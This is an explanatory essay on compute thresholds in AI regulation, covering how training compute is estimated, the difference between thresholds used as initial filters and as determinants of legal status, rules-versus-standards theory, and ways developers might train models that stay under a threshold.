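# Compute thresholds in AI law as a first filter or as the test of legal status

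## What a compute threshold is, and the two things a law can do with it

A compute threshold is an amount of computation set in law. If a developer uses more than that amount to train an AI model, the law attaches some consequence to the model or the developer. The thresholds apply to *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, and the best-known ones are 10^25 and 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 25 or 26 zeros). Compute thresholds first entered law through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI. The European Union adopted its AI Act, which has its own threshold, on 13 June 2024.

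A law can use a compute threshold in two ways. It can use the threshold to select models for closer examination, then base the developer's duties on the findings. Or it can base those duties on the threshold alone, so that no later finding changes them. Two laws with the same threshold can therefore treat the same model very differently, and an objection that rules out one use may only slightly weaken the case for the other.

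### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer runs text through the model in tokens (words or parts of words), measures how far the model's predictions are from the actual text, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Nearly all of this work is adding and multiplying numbers with a fractional part. These calculations are called floating-point operations, or FLOP.

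Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, not a speed. The two are easy to confuse because chip makers advertise chips in operations *per second*. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's rating would then be the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that pace a single chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25, so developers run thousands of them at once. The same paper estimates that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. These estimates use prices the paper calls optimistic and exclude staff costs.

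Nobody needs to count the operations one at a time. For most large language models a short formula comes close:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from a count of operations in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or four, making six per parameter per token. The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in the passage, which is small so long as the model is large compared with the length of the text it handles at once. Researchers who want more precision include this work. For example, *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of studying how models improve with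 size, keeps the 6 but adds a term for sequence length.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published the figures. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) the company's Llama Team reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The formula gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

and 3.8 × 10^25 is also the figure that the Llama Team reports for the main stage of training. The model therefore lies almost four times above the EU's line of 10^25, and well below the 10^26 in California's SB 53, a law that also takes a developer's revenue into account.

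The formula is easier to misapply to models known as mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, but only 13 billion are active at a time. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses the smaller number in the formula and gets 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the EU line. Using all 400 billion by mistake would give about 4 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above the line.

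Reasonable people can also disagree about which operations belong in the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on a mass of general data, partly because later refinement of a model (fine-tuning) usually added around 1 per cent when they wrote. The EU counts cumulatively. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, tells developers to include, for instance, the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even data they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. Computation used to test the finished model is excluded. Developers may choose their own method of estimation, as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent.

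A 30 per cent margin of error would not move Llama 3.1 405B across either threshold, but it could easily move a model at 1.1 × 10^25. The seriousness of such an error depends on what the law does at the threshold. If the developer only has to send a notice, a wrong estimate leads to an unnecessary notice or a missing one. But if the law uses the threshold to decide whether a model may exist at all, the rules for counting compute become its most important part.

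### Initial filter and determinant

Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguish a threshold used as an "initial filter" from one used as the "final determinant" of what safety measures a law requires.

An *initial filter* is a threshold that selects models for notification, evaluation or review, whose results then decide what further duties apply.

A *determinant* is a threshold that fixes a model's or developer's legal duties by itself, whatever later evidence shows.

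Filters of this sort are common outside AI. Heim and Koessler mention the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose ecological risk assessments begin by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. A thorough study follows only if it does, and exceeding the level is not enough to condemn the site. A minimum voting age, by contrast, is itself the legal test, and a person's knowledge of civics does not change the result.

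Few AI laws use a compute threshold purely as a first filter or purely as the test of legal status. Three tests are a better guide to how a law uses its threshold than the label its drafters prefer.

One way to tell whether a threshold is a first filter or the test of legal status is to look at what the law requires of developers whose models exceed it. The lightest requirement is to inform the authorities that the model exists. A heavier one is to have the model tested. Full safety duties are heavier still, and include reducing the risks that the tests reveal, guarding the model against theft and reporting serious incidents. The strictest laws would require a permit or ban the model. Some American proposals go that far. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes a 2024 bill under which developers of lower-compute models would register, while those of higher-compute models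 would need a permit before training or deployment. A ban leaves no further decision to make, but notices and tests provide information and leave the next decision open, so a threshold that triggers only these is closer to a first filter.

Another of the three tests is whether a model above the threshold can escape the duties through evidence about that model. A procedure for this is called an *exemption*. The EU has one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer may argue that its model lacks the capabilities the law presumes. This test is the closest of the three to the definitions, because a determinant is a threshold that later evidence cannot override. It is also the easiest to satisfy on paper. If officials never grant the exemption, or if obtaining it takes longer than the model stays on the market, compute alone still determines whether the duties apply.

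The remaining test is whether officials can bring a model below the threshold under the law. A decision to do so is a *designation*, and the EU allows for that too. Without this power, the developer of a model below the threshold has no duties under the law, even if there is alarming evidence that the model has a dangerous skill. This is true even if the law provides for careful review of every model *above* the threshold, so the same threshold can be a filter for large models and a determinant for small ones.

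The tests can give different answers, and it would be a mistake to add those answers up into a score. When the duties above the threshold are heavy, the chance of an exemption matters a great deal, because without it the developer of a harmless model has to meet all of them permanently. When the only duty is to send a short notice, an exemption would be nearly pointless, because applying for it could take more work than complying. The power to designate models below the threshold matters most where small models can do serious harm, and whether they can is a technical question that can't be settled by reading the statute.

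### Why the difference is one of degree

Every threshold used as a filter also settles some legal duty by itself. Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government of any model above 10^26 operations, and makes all further duties depend on an evaluation. Whether a developer must send the notice depends only on the number of operations. A developer who doesn't send it breaks the law, even if they are correctly certain that the model is safe. The threshold is as rigid as a voting age for notification and acts as a filter only for the later duties.

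A law that uses compute as a filter can also impose some duties as soon as a developer crosses the threshold. Heim and Koessler want compute to serve as a filter, yet they accept that crossing the threshold may immediately trigger some precautionary safety measures, such as stronger protection against theft, provided the developer can drop them once they prove unnecessary. At first, a developer might not notice any difference between such a law and one that uses compute as a determinant. The difference appears when the test results come in, because they can change the developer's duties only if compute is a filter.

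A law is harder to classify if it requires a report but makes no further duties depend on what the report contains. Under a strict reading of the definitions, its threshold is a determinant, though of a very modest duty. Heim and Koessler nevertheless regard the reporting requirements of the 2023 executive order as a proper use of a filter, because they gave the government sight of what developers were doing. Both descriptions are defensible. Stating which duty the threshold determines narrows the disagreement, and is more useful than asking whether the threshold is a determinant.

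Lawyers and researchers both say that a threshold "triggers" something, which obscures this distinction. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", but elsewhere uses "trigger" for specific requirements too. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note from the law firm Fenwick, Harned applies the word to the reporting obligations in the executive order. It would be equally accurate to say that a threshold triggers a ban. The word means that crossing the threshold has a legal effect, but doesn't specify whether the developer must fill in a form or end the project.

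### One harmless model under two laws

Suppose a company plans to train a very large model on satellite images and weather records, using 2 × 10^26 operations. The model will forecast storms extremely well but do nothing else. It won't be able to write software, and it will have no knowledge of chemistry or biology that a criminal could use. The company operates in a country whose law sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and covers models of every kind.

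If the threshold is purely a filter, the company estimates its compute from the model's design and the amount of data, which it can do before training starts, and notifies the regulator. It then submits the model to capability evaluations, which test what a model can do in dangerous fields such as cyberattack or biological weapons. If the tests find no dangerous capabilities, the regulator records the result and imposes no further duties. The company may then remove any extra security it had put in place as a precaution. The law has required it to file a notice, pay for the tests and wait for the results.

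Under a pure determinant, the company makes the same estimate, but that estimate alone determines the model's legal status. If the law imposes full safety duties above the threshold, the company must write a plan for preventing catastrophic misuse of its weather forecaster, protect the model against theft to the required standard, and report incidents for as long as the law requires. It may commission the same evaluations and get the same reassuring results, but these have no legal effect. It can avoid the duties only by training a smaller model or persuading the legislature to change the law. If the law instead bans training above the threshold, the company cannot train the model, so there will be no results to evaluate.

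This example favors the filter by assuming that the model is harmless. In practice, someone has to establish that, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that evaluators find it far harder to prove that a model lacks a capability than to show that it has one. The proof may be short for a weather model. For a general-purpose model that converses, writes code and was trained on most of the scientific literature, it could be long and expensive, and still leave doubt. The filter can also cost the developer more. If a determinant required only that the company publish a two-page safety statement, the company might well prefer that to months of testing, even though the statement served no purpose in its case.

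## Rules versus standards in setting a compute threshold

A legislature that wants to single out dangerous AI models can write a number into the law or leave officials to judge each model on its facts. Legal theorists call this the choice between rules and standards, and have studied it for half a century. Lawmakers fix the content of a *rule* before anyone acts, while officials or courts work out how a *standard* applies case by case. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a speed that suits the conditions is a standard. A compute threshold of 10^26 operations is also a rule. The matching standard might cover any model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and officials or courts would have to decide which models do.

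A compute threshold is a rule whether it serves as a first filter or as the test of legal status. With a filter, a later assessment follows, usually under a standard. The theory of rules and standards offers a way to estimate when that assessment is worth the effort.

### The price of precision

*An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) weighs the costs and benefits of making a law precise. A precise law takes effort to write, but people can then obey it and courts can enforce it at little expense. It also gives the wrong result in some cases its drafters did not foresee. On this view, a law can be too precise as well as too vague, and the best degree of precision depends on costs that vary from one field to another.

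Precision combines several qualities, which administrative lawyers call transparency, accessibility and congruence. A rule is transparent if its words mean the same thing to everyone, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it covers the conduct that lawmakers were worried about. For decades, the United States barred airline pilots from flying after they turned 60. Everybody understood the rule, and anyone who knew a pilot's date of birth could apply it. But it grounded many healthy pilots of 61 and not unfit pilots of 45. A ban on pilots who "pose an unreasonable risk of an accident" would have matched the purpose, but pilots could not have worked out from it when they had to stop flying.

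A compute threshold resembles a retirement age. It is fairly transparent, although disputes about which operations to count make it less so than an age limit. It is accessible to the developer, who knows the size of the model and the amount of data, but much less so to an outsider who knows neither. Its weak point is congruence, the fit between a rule and its purpose. A rule is *over-inclusive* when it covers cases that its purpose does not require, such as a weather-forecasting model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations or a healthy pilot of 61. It is *under-inclusive* when it misses cases that its purpose does require, such as a small model that is unusually good at designing pathogens or an unfit pilot of 45.

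Better drafting can reduce the mismatch between a compute threshold and the harm it targets, but not remove it. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained why in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule makes the law depend on a fact that usually accompanies a harm, instead of on the harm itself. When either occurs without the other, the rule gives the wrong result. Lawmakers could tell officials to ignore the rule in those cases, but officials would then have to check every case for the harm, and the rule would no longer decide anything.

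This argument matters for any law that exempts harmless models above a threshold. If officials grant an exemption whenever the evidence favours the developer, they are in effect applying a standard, and the threshold is only their starting point. How closely a real exemption resembles a standard depends on who has to prove what and how much the proof costs.

### Kaplow's comparison

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, shifted attention to when the content of a law is decided, rather than how vague the law is. Either way, someone has to find out which conduct is harmful. With a rule, lawmakers do that work once, before anyone acts. With a standard, an official or a court does it after a company has acted, so each company has to predict how its conduct will be judged. Rules therefore usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to follow and to apply.

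He also separated timing from complexity, which people often confuse, since a rule can be extremely detailed and a standard can be crude. Critics who call rules over-inclusive are often comparing a simple rule with a sophisticated standard, and a more detailed rule might solve the problem just as well. A single threshold at 10^26 operations is a simple rule. The 2023 executive order was slightly more complex because it added a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The second threshold made the order fit its purpose more closely, and it was also fixed in advance.

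The core of the comparison fits into a short formula. Let *D* be the extra cost of drafting the rule, *S* the amount that the rule saves each time someone has to apply the law, and *N* the number of cases. The rule pays when

N × S > D, or equivalently N > D / S.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a well-researched compute threshold costs $4 million more to draft than a general standard but saves $0.2 million per model, because neither the developer nor the regulator has to investigate whether the model counts as dangerous. The threshold breaks even at 4 / 0.2 = 20 models. The standard is cheaper if there are only 15 models, while the threshold saves $4 million overall if there are 40.

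So far the formula assumes that the rule and the standard make equally costly mistakes. If the rule's mistakes cost *E* more per case than the standard's, the net saving per case shrinks to *S* − *E*, and the rule pays when

N > D / (S − E),

provided that *S* is larger than *E*. With *E* at $0.15 million, the net saving falls to $0.05 million and the break-even point rises to 80 models. At $0.18 million it would be 200. At $0.2 million or more the rule never pays, however many models there are. A modest disagreement about the cost of errors can thus reverse the answer, and nobody has measured that cost for AI models.

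Most of the cost of drafting a compute threshold is research. The $4 million was for finding out which number separates the dangerous models from the others, and writing "10^25" into the bill adds almost nothing to that. A legislature that skips the research gets a worse number, and the resulting errors create expenses as the rule is applied to later cases.

### What AI development puts into the formula

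Rules work best when the same situation recurs often, as with speeding, but there are few frontier AI models. According to Pistillo and Villalobos's *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), around 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 operations at the end of December 2024, and no known model exceeded 10^26. On the invented figures above, the European threshold (10^25) would only just have broken even, assuming its errors added no cost, and the American one (10^26) would have covered no known models. Both counts are almost certainly too low today, because developers have since released several generations of models. But there are still far fewer such models than drivers, which favours standards.

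However, counting only the models above the threshold can understate a rule's usefulness. A developer at 10^24 operations also learns from the threshold that it has no duties, while under a standard it might have had to pay a lawyer to find out. *N* should therefore include every case whose status would be in doubt without the rule. A university group's tiny model would have a clear status under either kind of law, so the correct figure lies between the number of models above the threshold and the number of all models.

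Differences among models also favour standards, because a single number suits a varied group badly. A conversational model, a weather-forecasting model and a model of protein structure can use the same amount of compute but pose quite different dangers. A law can reduce the problem by covering only general-purpose models, as the EU's threshold does, or by setting separate thresholds for separate fields. Each extra threshold requires more drafting work and applies to fewer cases.

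Rapid change makes it harder for a rule to break even. Suppose ten models of doubtful status appear each year. A rule that needs 20 cases to break even has to stay accurate for two years, which is plausible, but one that needs 80 has to stay accurate for eight. Eight years ago OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2, a model that today's phones could run. If developers learn to get the same capabilities from less compute, a fixed threshold will also serve its purpose less well.

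Lawmakers can keep a threshold current by making the number easy to change. Pistillo and Villalobos report that the AI Act lets the European Commission amend its threshold in light of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have had a state agency update its figures from January 2027. Easy amendment avoids much of the work of redrafting, but it also takes away some of the predictability that made the number attractive, since a developer planning a training run for next year wants to know what the threshold will be.

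Predictability is the strongest argument for rules. In Kaplow's analysis, people are more likely to follow a rule when they can find out in advance, at little expense, what it requires. They may guess wrong about a standard whose content they learn only afterwards. A developer can estimate training compute from its plans, but it cannot test the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a training run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $70 million. Under a standard based on capabilities, a developer might spend that much before learning that it needed better security or should not have trained the model at all.

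How much this argument supports a determinant depends on which uncertainty matters to the developer. A filter also gives advance notice of the first step. A company above the threshold knows that it must report the model and submit it to tests, and it can budget for both, but it does not know whether the results will bring the model under the law. A determinant removes that uncertainty about coverage, but the company can still have very little idea what the law requires. If the duty is to "take reasonable care", working out what care is reasonable is harder than working out whether the law applies.

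A standard can also provide some certainty. Tax authorities in many countries will rule on a planned transaction before the taxpayer carries it out, and an AI regulator with enough staff could do the same for a planned training run. Courts can also make a standard more definite through precedent, as each decision clarifies a little more of what the law requires. But there are few frontier models, and their commercial lives are so short that a model may be obsolete before a court decides the first case about it.

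The theory can't settle the choice between a rule and a standard when the error term consists mainly of rare disasters. Suppose a compute threshold misses a small model that has a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million, fifty times the $0.2 million that the rule saves per case. But *E* is the difference between the errors of the rule and those of the standard, so this loss counts against the rule only if evaluators applying the standard would have caught the model. The comparison therefore depends less on legal fees than on how reliable capability evaluations are, which is a scientific question, and how likely the disaster is, which nobody knows.

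Comparing the total burdens of rules and standards also does not settle who should bear them. A rule might impose the smallest total burden and still have its errors fall mostly on a few small companies with harmless models, or on members of the public harmed by a model the rule missed.

### Who is covered and what they must do

Lawmakers usually choose between a rule and a standard at least twice in a regulatory law. They choose one for the trigger, which determines who is covered, and one for the obligations, which determine what those people must do. Existing AI laws include examples of all four combinations.

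| | Lawmakers fix the duty in advance | Officials or courts work out the duty |
|---|---|---|
| A rule decides who is covered | The 2023 executive order: above 10^26 operations, report specified information | EU duties for models with systemic risk: presumed above 10^25 operations, provide adequate cybersecurity |
| A standard decides who is covered | EU ban on systems that exploit vulnerable people and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm | EU duties for high-risk systems: unless a listed use poses no significant risk, reduce risk to an acceptable level |

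The executive order comes closest to a pair of rules. Its threshold determined which developers had to report, and it specified what they had to report, including the results of tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. But the number was partly a stopgap. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the Secretary of Commerce was to define the technical conditions for reporting, and a threshold of 10^26 operations applied until the Secretary did so.

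The AI Act combines a numerical trigger with open-ended duties for the largest models. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, which its developer can calculate. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate those risks and ensure adequate cybersecurity, and what counts as adequate is a matter of judgment. The trigger is not a pure rule, since a developer may contest the presumption.

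The lower row comes from parts of the AI Act that don't involve compute. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) examines how the Act sorts AI systems by risk. One provision prohibits systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The consequence, a ban, is clear, but someone has to judge the likelihood of harm to know whether it applies. For systems in listed sensitive fields, such as assisting judges in interpreting the law, both the condition and the consequence require judgment. A company may conclude that its system poses no significant risk and so avoid the high-risk class. Otherwise, it must keep the remaining risk at an acceptable level.

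A standard for deciding who is covered can also refer to compute. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 would have covered models trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect them to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The drafters wanted the bill to keep up with progress, so that it would still reach models if developers later achieved the same performance with a tenth of the compute. But a developer near the line would have had to predict its model's performance before training and defend the prediction afterwards. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the final version replaced this test with fixed amounts of compute and money. A draft AI law by Chinese scholars from the same year was even less specific. It referred to foundation models that had reached "a certain level" in compute, parameters or scale of use, without giving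 a figure.

A fixed threshold can be combined with flexible duties if the trigger and the duty are separate. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett and others, recommends that regulators of frontier developers begin with high-level principles, such as a requirement that systems be safe and secure, while closely supervising how developers comply and quickly building up their own expertise. It favors starting with principles because the risks are poorly understood, many safety practices are still immature, and developers are in the best position to improve those practices. A detailed rule written under these conditions could require the wrong safety measure and encourage box-ticking. The paper says that requirements should probably become more specific over time.

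All of these reasons concern the content of the duty, and none justifies leaving developers unsure whether they have one. A legislature could accept the whole argument and still use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide who must follow the principles. It would need some such device, because close supervision is only practical for a small number of companies. The paper therefore gives little support for replacing a compute threshold with a general standard, and more for letting the duties above the threshold change with the evidence.

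Gasiola and colleagues give another reason to take the requirement of close supervision seriously. Companies that both choose the method for measuring risk and apply it to their own systems can adjust the measurement until a system lands in a lower class, which the paper calls "risk hacking". According to the paper, neither the AI Act's impact assessment nor the Commission's later guidelines specify a method for calculating risk. The paper is about systems in sensitive uses and does not count how many companies have done this. But a developer that graded its own model against a principle of "adequate safety" would be just as tempted, and just as free, to adjust the measurement in its own favor.

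Kaplow's formula can help decide whether a compute threshold should be an initial filter or a determinant of legal status. Suppose, using the same invented figures, that 30 models of doubtful status appear while a threshold is in force. If crossing the threshold requires only a notice, the cost of covering a harmless model is close to zero. So is the cost of missing a dangerous one, if a notice alone would have done little to make it safe. The rule then breaks even at about 20 cases, so with 30 it saves money. If crossing the threshold brings permanent safety duties, each error is expensive. With the extra $0.15 million per case, the rule needs 80 cases to break even, so with 30 it loses money. On these figures, the law should use the threshold as an initial filter to decide who sends a notice, and an assessment of the model to decide who bears the safety duties.

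The calculation may favour filters more than real conditions would. A filter still requires an assessment of every model above the threshold, so it saves the cost of assessment only on the models below. If the assessment is unreliable, the standard also produces costly errors, which reduces *E* and strengthens the case for the determinant. With 100 models instead of 30, the determinant would be cheaper even if the other figures stayed the same. But whatever the figures, the heavier the duties, the more a legislature loses by using a rough number alone to decide which models they apply to.

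### Lobbying, favouritism and engineering around the number

Supporters of bright-line rules argue that a numerical threshold limits favoritism by officials. An official who decides case by case whether a company's model is "dangerous" can be lenient with a well-connected company and harsh with its rival, and outsiders will find this hard to prove. If the law sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the official has much less room to do so. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, took a similar general view in several recommendations from the 1970s. It urged precision on agencies that decided matters such as parole, changes of immigration status and the certification of foreign workers. Officials in these fields exercise discretion over one person at a time, much as an AI regulator would over one company at a time.

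The protection covers only the part of the law that the number controls. An official who cannot dispute that a favoured company's model exceeds 10^25 operations can still be lenient about whether the model's cybersecurity is adequate. Developers also make the compute estimate themselves, and the Commission's guidelines allow an error of up to 30 per cent, so there is some discretion near the threshold as well.

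A numerical threshold changes when and whom companies lobby. Under a standard, a company has reason to lobby the regulator every time one of its models comes up for review. Under a rule, it has reason to lobby the legislature before the number becomes law and again at each revision. That may be an improvement, because the legislature works more openly and a higher threshold also benefits the company's competitors. Economists who study interest groups have suggested that a single rule covering many activities can dilute any one group's influence for this reason. But the dilution is weak when only a handful of developers are near the frontier and everyone involved knows which companies an increase from 10^25 to 10^26 would exempt.

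SB 1047 shows that setting a numerical threshold does not end the political argument. The legislature passed the bill with fixed figures, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, he wrote that the key to the debate was whether to regulate by cost and computations or to evaluate a system's actual risks. He objected to using a rule at all, so a better-researched number would not have met his objection.

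The opposite worry is that with a fixed number, developers know exactly what to avoid. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, observes that people devise schemes to get around simple legal commands. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar whom Pistillo and Villalobos cite, argues that the AI Act's threshold rewards developers for getting models under it, whether or not the models become less dangerous.

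Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a developer could stay under a compute threshold, most simply by splitting the training. Suppose a company has a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, and continues training it on general data with another 3 × 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. If the law counts the second stage as separate fine-tuning, neither stage crosses a threshold of 10^26, although a model trained from scratch with the same total would. The executive order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting it once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, because they found a statistically significant performance gain of around 2 per cent at about that point. The second stage in the example is 37.5 per cent of the original compute, so it would count.

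A company can also train a new model using an existing one. In *distillation*, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing models in this and similar ways can reduce the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. A developer could then use 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU threshold, to produce a model that would have taken 5 × 10^25 from scratch. The Commission's guidelines have since limited this way of staying below the threshold by counting the computation that generates private synthetic training data. In *model expansion*, a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it instead of starting again, which saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute.

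A developer can get around a training threshold by letting a model do more computation each time it answers a question, for instance by working through many attempts before replying. This is the hardest route for a law to block. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer than is economically optimal can usually make up for about 100 times less in training. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^26, at a much higher price per answer. That price would be prohibitive for most customers, but it might not be for someone who needed only a few answers.

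These techniques could take a model under a threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos call them potential loopholes, but do not document a developer that used one to escape a law. Such a case would be difficult to observe, since companies use distillation and efficient training to save money. A regulator looking at a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations can't easily tell whether its developer was trying to avoid the law or reduce costs. The motive hardly matters for safety, because the capable model escapes the threshold either way.

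Lawmakers could respond by making the rule more complex. A law could count fine-tuning above 15 per cent, multiply the compute of distilled models by ten, and adjust for computation used in answering. This would still be a rule in Kaplow's sense, because lawmakers would have set all of it in advance, and he accepts that more complexity may cut costs where it prevents evasion. But each adjustment relies on estimates that Pistillo and Villalobos themselves consider rough, taken from experiments that were not designed for the purpose. Each adjustment also makes the threshold harder to apply before training. At some point a developer would need an expert opinion to learn whether the law covers it, which would remove the main advantage of using a number.

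Replacing the number with a standard would not end strategic behaviour either. Risk hacking is one example. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) identifies another, which arises because a company knows better than the regulator what compliance would cost it. The paper drops Kaplow's assumption that these costs are public knowledge and concludes that standards then allow strategic action that rules avoid. Companies can adjust their models to fit a rule, but a standard gives them a chance to influence what the law requires. For example, if an AI regulator judged whether security was adequate by what developers had managed so far, every developer would have a reason to manage less.

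How hard a company will try to stay below a compute threshold depends on what it would gain. A sensible developer would not redesign a training run costing tens of millions of dollars to avoid sending the government a short notice, but it might well do so to avoid years of safety duties, and almost certainly would to avoid a ban. Engineering around the threshold is therefore a much more serious objection to a threshold that determines legal status and brings heavy duties than to one used as a first filter. Developers will also try to stay below a filter, however, if they expect the tests that follow to be slow, expensive or likely to end in heavy duties.

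## The argument that compute should only be a first screen

The researchers who have defended compute thresholds at greatest length want compute to serve only as an initial filter. Heim and Koessler take this view, and so does *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, extend it to other kinds of thresholds. The agreement among these papers carries less weight because Heim worked on two of the three and so did Koessler.

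Their argument has four premises:

1. A developer can know a model's training compute before training ends, but not its capabilities.
2. Compute tracks risk only roughly.
3. Close examination is expensive, so regulators have to aim it.
4. Evaluations reveal more about risk than compute does.

The conclusion is that the law should use compute to select models and evaluations to decide which measures apply to them. This doesn't quite follow from the four premises, which leave open what a law should do with an imperfect indicator of risk. Heim and Koessler supply the missing step by arguing that the cruder the indicator, the less burdensome and more provisional the duties based on it should be.

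Koessler and colleagues apply this principle to three kinds of threshold, which differ in how close they come to measuring harm itself.

| Threshold | What it measures | Its function |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Initial filter for further scrutiny, oversight and precautions such as security |
| Capability | What the model can do | Main trigger for additional safety measures, including fast ones such as a pause |
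| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | In theory the best test of whether more safety measures are necessary, but still immature |

Risk thresholds are routine in older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can estimate that probability because they have decades of flight history. AI has very little comparable history, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those capability thresholds. When they wrote, several companies had adopted capability thresholds, but no regulator had.

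### Compute comes early, capability comes late

Developers can estimate compute from their plans, and the EU relied on this when it drafted the AI Act. According to the Act's preamble, developers allocate compute up front, so they can know before training finishes whether a model will cross the threshold. Capabilities are much harder to predict. Heim and Koessler regard researchers' forecasts of them as highly unreliable because the forecasters disagree so much.

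The compute screen comes before evaluations because some harm can occur before release. For example, someone could steal a new model from the developer's servers before it has been evaluated. Security therefore has to be in place during training, when compute is one of the few things anyone knows about the model.

The premise is slightly too strong, since developers can test a partly trained model and learn something about its capabilities. A more serious problem is that the main training run does not determine what the finished product can do. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that later improvements, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, then improves it by the equivalent of a fivefold increase in training compute. The product performs like a model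 trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, but its actual training compute stays well below a threshold of 10^26.

Heim and Koessler answer that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to leave a margin. They also doubt that such improvements will let a model skip several generations, and point out that some work better on larger models, so the biggest should stay ahead. However, a lower threshold covers more harmless models.

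Another answer is to count more kinds of compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, considers this in response to models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. A law could count the computation spent on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, or even the computation spent on answers. Including reinforcement learning fits the premise well, since developers can plan it as they plan the rest of training. But counting the computation spent on answers undermines the premise, because the amount depends on customers and nobody knows it until the model is in use.

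### A rough proxy for risk

More compute usually lowers a model's *loss*, the measure of how far its predictions are from the actual text. A model with lower loss is usually more capable, and a more capable model usually poses greater risk. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because none of these relationships is exact.

Each link in the chain from compute to risk adds imprecision. Suppose the correlation at each of the three links is 0.8, which most statisticians would call strong, in a simple linear model where each quantity depends directly only on the one before it. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. The square of that is 0.26, so compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. The 0.8 is invented, and the true correlations may be higher or lower.

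The last link, from capability to harm, is probably the weakest. A model that finds security flaws is dangerous if attackers use it first, but may be beneficial if defenders do. The risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can cope with an attack, and compute has no bearing on either. The middle link, from loss to capability, can also be uneven, because a capability sometimes seems to appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly.

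In a 2024 essay on the limits of compute thresholds, the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned the use of compute as a proxy for risk and warned that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from Cohere, the company where Hooker then led a research lab, cites growing evidence that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk.

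Her critique is awkward for the argument, which works only if compute is a poor but still useful guide to risk. There would be little need for a second stage if compute tracked risk closely, and no reason to use compute for the first stage if it barely tracked risk.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the function a threshold should have, which is to set aside the large majority of models that are highly unlikely to cause large-scale harm. A crude measure can do that without ranking models by danger. They also expect that if the link between compute and risk weakens, it will do so gradually, giving regulators time to adjust. Even Cohere, a critic, recommends replacing static thresholds with dynamic ones, which is closer to revising the approach than rejecting it.

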